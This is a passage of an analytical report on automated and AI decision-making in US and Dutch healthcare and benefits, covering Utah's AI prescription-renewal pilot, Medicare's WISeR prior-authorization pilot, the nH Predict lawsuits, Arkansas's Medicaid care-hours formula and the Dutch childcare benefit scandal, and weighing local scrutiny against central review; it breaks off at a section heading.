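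When an AI renews a prescription, a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug, and the AI decides whether anything has changed enough to stop. That decision is often easy, which is the best argument for automating it. But a patient's own doctor might notice that she has lost weight or seems confused, and the patient may not think to report either to a computer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should need access to the patient's record from an in-person provider, weighing the record's advantages against how much information doctors elsewhere routinely have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a hurried doctor may also approve a refill request without reviewing much information.

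Doctronic's own research helped persuade the state. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%. The treatment figure can be higher because different diagnoses often call for the same treatment. But agreement with a clinician does not prove that either was correct, and handling urgent-care cases is a different task from monitoring someone's blood pressure for years.

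A patient harmed by a telehealth doctor can sue the doctor or complain to the state medical board, which can discipline the doctor. Software has no medical license for a board to revoke. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI system. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care to expect from software and whether the doctor who wrote the original prescription shares any blame.

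Most checks on Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in Utah take place inside the company. Under the pilot's design, according to Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and Doctronic must send the state a monthly report. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a doctor, but that doctor works for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the state to require changes. It also mentions anecdotal reports of benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

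The pharmacist may be the last local professional to see the prescription. Patients are unlikely to catch a mistaken renewal themselves because they got what they asked for, as with the Medicare pilot's blanket approvals in Ohio.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So out of 100 requests, the AI would have recommended renewing 72, and a doctor would have objected to six or seven of those. The doctor may only have wanted more information, so an objection does not mean that the renewal was dangerous. But if the same rates held once doctors stopped checking in advance, those six or seven renewals would go to the pharmacy.

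The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to agree. The state's AI office has started an independent review, which should be more informative.

Utah's doctors have objected to the pilot but could not stop it. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in April the state's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown, saying that automated refills bypass important safeguards, and that officials kept the program running. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Doctors have a financial interest in requiring visits, but they are also best placed to know what a refill visit reveals.

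### How far the telehealth results apply to AI

AI could reach rural patients whom telehealth has missed. Mental health specialists who work by video can see only a limited number of people, and the Medicare study suggests that they fill their time with patients they already have. An AI system can take on a new patient in a remote county without dropping another. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, AI care should be compared with no care at all.

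The same lack of limits could make AI a stronger competitor in places that have a local doctor. Some prescription renewals come with a paid visit, and a rural practice that loses many of those visits loses steady income. But one aim of Utah's pilot is to reduce clinicians' workload, and a doctor with too many patients may be glad to give up refills and spend the time on harder work.

The gateway effect might also be weaker. An urban hospital that sees a rural patient by video can invite her in for surgery, but an independent AI company has no operating room. The company may refer her to the nearest hospital, which would give that hospital more work. If a large urban hospital system ran the AI, it would have a strong incentive to refer her to its own hospitals. No study has yet measured where AI clinicians send their patients.

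A single AI system would also repeat its mistakes across patients more than a group of telehealth doctors would.

### Doctors who stay but lose skill

Local scrutiny of automated decisions could weaken even if local doctors keep all their patients. James Webb, the radiologist in Tulsa, could spot a mistaken Medicare refusal because he trusted his own findings. A doctor who has come to rely on software for such findings may be less able to challenge a decision made by other software.

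The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. The centers then did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it.

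Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is statistically significant, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

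The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments for the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths.

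Another figure from the study makes lost skill a less certain explanation. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI normally raises detection. A 2023 review of 21 randomized trials by Hassan and colleagues found rates of 44% with AI and 36% without. So either the doctors' attention had slipped too far for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer growths or quicker examinations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though it may be long enough to pick up a bad habit.

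If the AI always worked and was always available, patients might do better overall even with less skilled doctors. The loss of skill matters when the system fails or when a doctor has to judge whether it is wrong. Utah's early safeguard depends on physicians who can tell a bad prescription renewal from a good one, and they may get worse at this if they routinely approve the decisions of a system that is usually right.

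AI can also build skill. The seed sorters who studied their machine's images learned to see patterns they had missed, and a rural doctor who rarely sees a certain disease could learn from software trained on thousands of cases. Such learning probably depends on whether the doctor commits to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Hospitals could test whether AI builds skill by having doctors do some of their examinations unaided, tracking the results for years instead of months, and comparing them with those of doctors who have not yet started using AI.

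## Insurers' algorithms and the doctors who appeal

Doctors and their staff spend part of each week asking insurers to approve treatments and disputing refusals. This form of local scrutiny is unusually well documented because private Medicare plans have to report how many requests they refuse and how many appeals succeed. The figures mainly help show whether people contest and appeal decisions, which is the third link in the argument about local checks, and are less useful for judging how many errors go uncorrected.

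Senator Cantwell's office, which has criticized the Medicare pilot, describes the case of Edgerly, a patient in Washington State who needed an injection near his spine for severe back pain. The request for approval was submitted by early February 2026 and refused on March 4. Edgerly could not drive or leave the house. He canceled an anniversary cruise and tried unsuccessfully to pay for the injection himself. His provider challenged the refusal and won approval on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, and Edgerly was able to walk again after the injection.

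### From request to outside review

The pilot's official name is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and send in the bill. But GAO explains that if she treats first, the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. A request for approval can go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What the treating doctor can add |
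|---|---|---|
| Request | The practice | Her notes and test results |
| First review | The vendor's software and staff | Nothing further |
| Sign-off on a refusal | A licensed clinician working for the vendor | Nothing further |
| Resubmission | The practice | Missing records and a fuller explanation |
| Doctor-to-doctor call | The treating doctor and a clinician working for the vendor | Things she knows but did not write down |
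| First appeal | The regional contractor that refused the claim | A letter and more records |
| Outside review | An independent contractor, then a judge | A letter, and testimony at a hearing |

Until the call, the vendor has only the written record. On the phone, a doctor can tell the reviewer that the last injection gave her patient four good months, although the chart mentions only that the pain came back. The reviewer still has to apply Medicare's coverage criteria, so the doctor's information helps only if it bears on one of them.

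Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, tells practices that formal appeal rights apply if they give the refused treatment anyway and Medicare then denies the claim. Edgerly had not yet had his injection, so what the senator's office calls an appeal was probably a resubmission. A practice that wants an independent reviewer therefore has to provide care it may never be paid for. It might take that risk on an injection, but probably not on an implanted nerve stimulator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

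Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, allow an appeal before treatment. The insurer first reviews its own refusal. If it upholds the refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask.

### What the work costs a practice

According to The Hertel Report, physicians in the American Medical Association's annual survey reported completing an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week. If each takes 20 minutes, that is about 13 hours of work a week. A group of ten doctors would have enough of this work to employ three people full time, who could learn each insurer's rules. A doctor practicing alone has only enough for about a third of a full-time job, so she may have to give it to the person who answers the phone or do it herself in the evening.

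Small defects in a vendor's system add to the hours staff spend on requests. In Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, the vendor's questions and answers for Washington State, someone asks why a practice has to resubmit everything after a refusal and why staff cannot correct a wrong ID number on a request that Virtix has dismissed. Virtix has since made some of this easier. Its *WISeR Model* describes a new button for copying a case and a case list that now shows patients' names.

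No official figures show whether small or rural practices have more requests refused or appeal less often. KFF explains that Medicare Advantage insurers report only totals for each contract, which usually covers several plans. Medicare has begun collecting figures by plan and type of service and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027, but those figures will not show the size or location of the doctor's practice.

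Small practices probably appeal less, because a large one can spread the cost of specialist staff over more patients. Hospitals in Washington State told the state hospital association that they had added staff to handle the pilot's paperwork, which a solo doctor can't easily do. But a solo doctor probably knows the patient better than a billing department does, and may write a more convincing appeal letter.

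### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 that could cover thousands of people in 21 states, as Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

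The suit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. The algorithm compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

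Such an estimate can be accurate for a group and still wrong for many of the people in it. Suppose patients like Lokken typically need 20 days. Some go home after 12 because a daughter has moved in, and others need 35 because they live alone up a flight of stairs. A nurse at the bedside can learn about a patient's living arrangements, but the database may not record them.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how closely staff followed the projected length of stay. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, a case manager could let one patient stay longer by sending others home sooner. Either way, she would have little room to act on what a patient's own doctor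 told her.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It calls the tool a guide to the help a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be formally true even if the plaintiffs are right, because when employees are afraid to depart from a forecast, it effectively determines coverage even if a person formally makes the decision.

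In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. Potter reports that by late September 2026 the plaintiffs had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. The court has not yet ruled on whether the company wrongly cut off anyone's care. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of these refusals were overturned when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did so. If that is right, two of every 1,000 patients who received a refusal appealed, and they usually won. We don't know how strong the other 998 cases were. These patients had just left the hospital, and Medicare's rules entitle them to as little as two days' notice before coverage ends.

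### WISeR's vendors and their pay

A fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists one vendor for each of WISeR's six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Several have ties to private insurers. *Inside CMS’s Troubling WISeR Vendor List*, from Potter's newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that Humata's investors include a fund backed by UnitedHealth Group, and that Cohere has funding and contract ties to Humana. These ties mean that some of the same firms shape reviews in both private and traditional Medicare, though they do not show that insurers influence decisions in the pilot.

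WISeR's vendors receive a share of the money Medicare does not spend and earn nothing for approvals, whereas the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal by taking the average amount Medicare pays for the treatment in that region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the vendor's work.

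The quality adjustment is weak, since low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records released to EFF. A vendor that took the full 10% cut could make up for it by refusing 11% more requests, provided none of the extra refusals were overturned (0.9 × 1.11 is about 1).

CMS has other ways to discourage bad refusals. It audits the vendors, and can withhold their pay or remove them from the program. It pays a vendor only once for each patient and service, and nothing if the practice gets the refusal reversed. The vendor must also bear the cost of every resubmission. A doctor who keeps resubmitting a request therefore makes the refusal less profitable for the vendor, which keeps its fee if the doctor gives up.

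### The human signature

Virtix promises that the clinician who must review each refusal is a board-certified physician. Some states require something similar of private insurers. The value of the promise depends on how long the clinician spends on each case and whether she feels free to disagree with the software. A separate lawsuit alleges that a system at the insurer Cigna let the company's doctors sign refusals in batches, at about one per second, which would be too fast to read the files.

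The only figures that give some indication of how much human review matters in WISeR come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* puts approval rates there at about 62% on first submission and 84% after physician review. If both rates cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, and so did far more than confirm the initial decisions. But some of those 22 may have been approved because the practice sent a missing document, which software could have accepted just as well.

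A doctor in Tulsa who wants to complain about a pattern of refusals may also struggle to find out who is responsible, because accounts differ. GAO concluded that the vendors in effect decide. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Think Global Health claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, and that the AI differs little from text-analysis software that insurers have used for decades. Humata's chief executive also suggested to the publication that CMS has authority over refusals.

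### Refusals and delays in the pilot

EFF's records show that two of the vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer had planned to start by approving every request in Ohio. The gap between states is disturbing, even though Medicare's coverage rules vary somewhat by region. Incomplete requests or a different mix of treatments may explain part of it.

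Comparing Oklahoma with Texas would be a fairer test. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* shows that the two states share a regional contractor, and therefore its local coverage rules, but have different vendors, Humata and Cohere. If the two companies refuse requests for similar patients at very different rates, the difference probably comes from the vendors.

Delays were severe at first. Medicare's standard for a routine request is three days, but the University of Washington's medical system reported averages of 15 to 20, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*, and hospitals began scheduling procedures by approval date instead of medical urgency. In New Jersey, CMS found 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days.

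Hanson is right that CMS's letters to the vendors cover only the first three months and do not show that patients lost necessary care. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Things went better in Texas from early on. A Cohere spokesperson told the Texas Medical Association that the company approves most online requests in real time. The long waits may therefore have resulted more from a rushed launch than from distant review itself.

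Nobody outside the program can check whether the others have caught up. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that in June 2026 the lawmakers asked CMS for figures on refusals, delays and appeals in each state, complaining that it had released no comprehensive data. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee has approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the ban has not become law, and the pilot can run until the end of 2031.

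### Appeals in national figures

The latest national figures on private plans are for 2024. KFF has comparable appeals data for traditional Medicare only up to 2022. Before WISeR, traditional Medicare required approval for only a few services.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Refused in full or in part | 7.7% | 27.6% |
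| Refusals appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that overturned the refusal | 80.7% | 28.7% |

Refusal and appeal rates differ widely among insurers. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Centene reversed 95.5% of its appealed refusals.

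Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million refusals that private plans issued in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals, about 380,000, succeeded. That rate does not show how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong. Depending on that number, the share of all refusals that should have been reversed could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%.

Doctors presumably appeal the refusals they think they can overturn, which would make the appealed cases stronger than the rest. The traditional Medicare data give this some support. Suppliers and patients appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of the time, whereas for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26%. But for hospital outpatient services they appealed only 6.6% and won 22%, so something besides selection also affects the success rate. Selection can also have the opposite effect,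 because people who are too ill, or whose doctor is too busy, may drop excellent cases.

A refusal overturned on appeal may have been defensible given the file the insurer had. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Even in such cases, the patient still waited for care.

Measuring errors among refusals that nobody appealed requires examining a random sample of refusals. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report on the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, using refusals from one week in June 2019. Its reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had reported in 2018 that about 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. The reports cover different years, but the contrast shows how misleading the overturn rate can be as a measure of errors among all refusals.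 Even at 13%, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests in 2024.

The inspector general's reviewers did not know the patients, but working from records, they found errors that nobody local had managed to reverse. This supports using distant audits, at least for mistakes that the records show.

### The case for central review

Insurers and CMS argue that treating doctors are often the wrong people to trust, since many earn more when they provide more treatment. CMS adds that an unnecessary procedure costs money and can also injure the patient through complications such as infection.

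Randomized trials have found that knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, one of the services in WISeR, relieves pain no better than a sham operation. A surgeon would have trouble learning this from her own patients, however well she knows them. Arthritis pain comes and goes, people tend to seek surgery when it is at its worst, and many who feel better afterwards would have improved without it. A distant reviewer who has the trial results may judge the operation's value better than she can.

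Central review can also save money. An earlier program that required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. Medicare extended the program nationwide after concluding that it met the requirements on savings and care.

Neprash and Barnett used WISeR as a natural experiment in a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026, comparing the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarizes the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Epidural steroid injections, the treatment Edgerly was waiting for, fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so a general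 decline in medical care in the pilot states is unlikely to explain the results. The data cover all patients, including those outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may well be larger.

Fewer procedures could mean less waste or more people in Edgerly's position, and Neprash and Barnett could not tell which. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Perhaps doctors learned how to document their requests, or perhaps patients stuck in the winter backlog had their injections in the spring, in which case part of the apparent saving came from procedures that were delayed rather than avoided.

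Insurers can limit the burden on careful doctors through gold carding, which exempts those whose requests nearly always meet the rules. UnitedHealth has a national gold carding program, and WISeR also provides for exemptions. A rural doctor who orders a treatment only a few times a year may take longer to build the record she needs to qualify. Undark (2026) reports that private insurers also promised in 2025 to require approval for fewer services, but The Hertel Report cites newspaper reporting that there is limited evidence they have done so.

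### Appeals written by AI

Services such as Fight Health Insurance, Counterforce Health and Claimable use AI to draft appeals for patients. The software reads the refusal letter, looks for the insurer's criteria and relevant research, and writes a letter that a patient or doctor can edit. General chatbots can do much the same. For a small practice, this could cut an hour's work to a few minutes of checking. The most room for improvement is in the 88% of Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appeals.

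Good evidence on whether appeal tools work is hard to find. A company's advertised success rate of 80% is weak evidence that its tool helps, because Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed that often without it. Its customers may also have stronger cases than most. A convincing trial would offer the tool to a random half of patients who had been refused treatment and count how many in each half eventually got it. A tool could also help more patients while lowering the success rate. If it doubled the number of appeals and the extra ones succeeded half as often, the rate would drop to about 60%, but 50% more patients would win.

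It is also unclear who uses these tools. Rural residents use AI less in general, and frail patients whose nursing care is ending may need a relative to use the tools for them. The local doctor's office is a good place for such a tool because its staff could use it for all their patients, including those who have never used a chatbot.

The software cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded. An AI tool could have drafted a letter from the notes of James Webb, the Tulsa radiologist, and perhaps detected that they contradicted the refusal, but only because he had made them. A patient with no regular doctor might get an equally well-written letter but have no recent examination to attach to it. AI therefore seems more likely to help a local doctor do more in an appeal than to replace her, at least while reviewers ask for clinical records.

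If appeals become easy to write, insurers will presumably respond by approving more requests at the start, hiring more reviewers, or using AI to answer the appeals as well. Approving more requests at the start would help patients. Using AI to answer appeals could be harmless when the only problem was missing documents, because a quick automatic reversal would fix it. It is more worrying when the first refusal came from a misreading that a similar model might repeat.

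Patients would then depend on the outside reviewers, who have limited time. In the mid-2010s, more than 800,000 Medicare appeals were waiting for a hearing before a judge, and a federal court eventually ordered the government to clear them. People wrote those appeals without AI. If software doubles the number of appeals that reach a judge and the number of judges stays the same, a patient with a good case could win too late to matter.

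## Local lawyers against benefit decisions in Arkansas and the Netherlands

A patient who appeals an insurer's refusal usually has help from a doctor's office, but someone whose public benefits the state has cut may have only a legal-aid lawyer, if one is available. In Arkansas and the Netherlands, such lawyers collected cases that looked like individual misfortunes and showed that an agency was repeating the same mistake. Both histories bear on the last two links in the argument about local checks, whether people challenge decisions and whether more errors stand when they don't, but neither tests whether distant suppliers drive lawyers away.

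### A formula in place of a nurse

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays caregivers to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. A state nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. The weekly maximum was 48 hours for elderly people and 56 for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

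Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm that represents poor people for free, described the changes in a handout for clients, *ARChoices*. From 2013 nurses asked more than 280 questions instead of about 30, but they still set the hours. In January 2016 the state merged two programs into ARChoices and began using a formula, Resource Utilization Groups, to set the hours instead.

Only about 60 of the answers counted. They covered diagnoses such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, treatments such as dialysis, and how much help a person needed to eat, turn over in bed or use the toilet. Nurses generally scored such tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The software then followed a 16-page printed flowchart to put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month,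 and the nurse could no longer make up the difference.

Three organizations shared responsibility for the result. interRAI, an international network of health researchers, designed the groups. Arkansas decided how many hours each group would get, and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. A software company ran the calculation.

A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the program, about 4,000, had lost hours. One woman with cerebral palsy had her hours cut from 56 a week to 32. In the state lawsuit that followed, clients alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The top group was supposed to get 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it.

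Officials said the state made the change because leaving hours to nurses invited favoritism, though the people affected saw no evidence of it. The Arkansas Department of Human Services adds in *Court ordered information* that the federal government had approved the merged program on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. Some people gained hours. Ginger Elder, who later sued the state over a different system, received increases in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The state never published figures on the size of the gains and losses, so it is impossible to say whether the formula left people worse off on average.

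### From complaints to a coding error

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and held elected office in his small hometown, was one of the first people to complain. He had been through an earlier dispute over his hours and contacted Kevin De Liban, an attorney at Legal Aid. About 100 people came to Legal Aid over the next year or so. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of them. Their conditions had not improved, and the nurses who visited them could not explain the cuts.

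That was only about one in 40 of the people who had lost hours, and their complaints did not prove that anything was wrong. If nurses had been too generous, a correct formula would also have cut hours, and people would have complained just as much.

The proof came from a lawsuit that Legal Aid of Arkansas announced in *Legal Aid files lawsuit against DHS* (2016) on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman with advanced dementia. At the trial that October, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the system, whether he could sort a client by hand. Fries worked through Jacobs's assessment and reached a different result than the state's software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted a mistake and promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

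The software company had used a version of the formula that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later estimated that this hurt about 19% of the people in the program, though he considered the choice between versions a close call rather than an error. The software also had a plain coding error in how it handled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor's failure came to light only through the litigation.

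Individual appeals had not exposed either problem. De Liban says that nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage won, and that most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. By contrast, about four in five appeals against private Medicare plans succeed. A hearing officer in Arkansas could check whether a nurse had recorded an answer correctly, but probably could not tell whether the software had processed it correctly. Even the director of the responsible division testified that he did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

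Turning complaints into evidence of a systemic fault therefore took several steps. One person had to see enough cases to notice what they had in common, and she had to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a client's health having improved. A lawsuit then forced the agency to produce its records and experts. Finally, someone who understood the rules recalculated a real case and found where the software had not followed them.

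In a 2017 order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the federal court awarded Legal Aid $75,780 for 378.9 hours of work at $200 an hour, half of what Legal Aid had requested. The lawyers had therefore asked to be paid for about 758 hours, and had already chosen to leave some out. Few people who qualify for Medicaid could have paid for even a small part of that work.

### What winning changed

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with Jacobs that the state's notices had not properly explained the cuts, and ordered the state to improve them. The judge rejected her other main claim, that the state lacked standards people could find out and understand, and later called that claim "the core of the case". The state could therefore keep using the formula if it improved its notices. Jacobs had died by the time the court awarded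 the fees.

Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. A judge quickly barred the state from reducing their hours, but at first the order protected only them. In May 2018 he barred the state from using the formula for anyone, because it had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Neither court ruled that the formula itself was inaccurate or unfair.

The victory also had drawbacks. The state said that the ruling, combined with federal guidance, left it unable to enroll new people. The Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue assessments. Some of those applicants presumably needed care as badly as Legal Aid's clients did. The state also temporarily reinstated the formula through an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that order in April 2019, as the newspaper reported in *Justices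 overturn contempt of court order*.

Arkansas began using a new system in January 2019. Nurses employed by Optum, a company owned by UnitedHealth, ask the questions, an algorithm decides who is eligible, and state nurses have some discretion over hours. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes these changes as improvements, but also reports that the new assessment found about 30% of the people in the program ineligible. The criteria had not changed, and according to De Liban, neither had the clients' conditions. The new assessment may have correctly identified people who had never qualified, but at least some of the new decisions were wrong.

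Elder's was one of them. She had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week when the state decided she was ineligible. She appealed in time to keep her care until a hearing, but the state ended it anyway, on the day it received her appeal. According to the allegations in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), an order of the same federal court, her two months without care ended on May 26, 2019, three days after she sued. The state later withdrew its decision. She and two other plaintiffs alleged that about 30 people had lost care the same way, and that the state restored it only after their lawyers intervened.

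Legal Aid had warned the department about this problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019, as it recounts in *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). The department fixed the problem only after a federal appeals court allowed the plaintiffs to seek damages from individual officials. The settlement paid $460,000, including legal fees, and required better notices and staff training. It also requires the department to send Legal Aid regular reports and meet with it every quarter, so the local lawyers no longer have to infer problems from the clients who happen to call.

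### How the Dutch authority pursued parents

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and most of them if the family's income is low. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount later, so it can demand back money that parents have already spent.

For years the authority applied an "all or nothing" rule. Parents who could not document every cost they were supposed to have paid had to return the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90%, and a mother could prove that she had paid €9,500. She would have to repay the full €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would entitle her to €8,550 and require her to repay only €450. Officials also labeled many parents grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest, and then refused them affordable payment plans.

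From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help decide whom to investigate. The model learned from past applications and scored new ones for the likelihood of mistakes or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high.

Officials did much of the harm without the model. In 2013 the authority set up a team to look for fraud by intermediaries such as childcare agencies. After an investigation of Dadim, an agency in Eindhoven that matched families with childminders, the benefits department stopped payments to more than 300 of its client families, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. The department treated the families as suspects because it suspected the agency. The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials applying a harsh rule turned small gaps in paperwork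 into large debts.

### A lawyer in Helmond

Eva González Pérez runs a small legal-aid practice with colleagues in Helmond, near Eindhoven, and has worked on the scandal since 2014, according to Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together*. She represented parents as well as the agency, Dadim, so she could see that hundreds of families had lost their benefits at about the same time and that the agency was the only obvious connection between them. A lawyer with a single client from Dadim might have assumed that the client had lost some receipts.

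But that pattern also fitted the authority's theory that the agency was dishonest. To tell the two explanations apart, someone had to check, family by family, whether the children had really been in care and whether the parents had paid. Parents who had sent in their papers often received no clear explanation of what was missing.

Her background may have helped parents trust her. Utrecht University's *The career of ... Eva González Pérez* describes how she moved from Spain to Eindhoven at age two and grew up in a migrant family. Many of the parents also had migrant backgrounds.

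She did not get everything right. She filed complaints against two members of the fraud team, but an independent committee's draft report found that the team's staff had not been involved in stopping the payments, though the team had shared parts of its investigation with the department that stopped them. The draft was not published because she withdrew the complaints in 2022. Someone close to the victims can recognize a wrong without knowing exactly who inside a distant agency caused it.

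### Why the courts sided with the state

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, long accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, and lower courts mostly followed. Under that reading, a judge only had to decide whether a mother could document all her costs. If she could not, the size of the debt made no difference. Hundreds of separate hearings could end in the same harsh result without any judge having to consider the families together.

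The law may not have required this. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration at the University of Groningen, said that courts had not been obliged to "rubber stamp" such disproportionate decisions (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019 and concluded in its own review two years later that it had kept to it for too long.

### Help from national institutions

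The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported on the Dadim families in 2017 and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer inside the tax authority, had already advised in a memo that March that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

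Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws found that the problem extended well beyond one agency, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. The data protection authority established that the tax authority had processed nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. A lawyer for an individual client could hardly have shown this, because it required access to the tax authority's systems.

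A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, criticized parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

### The harm and the compensation

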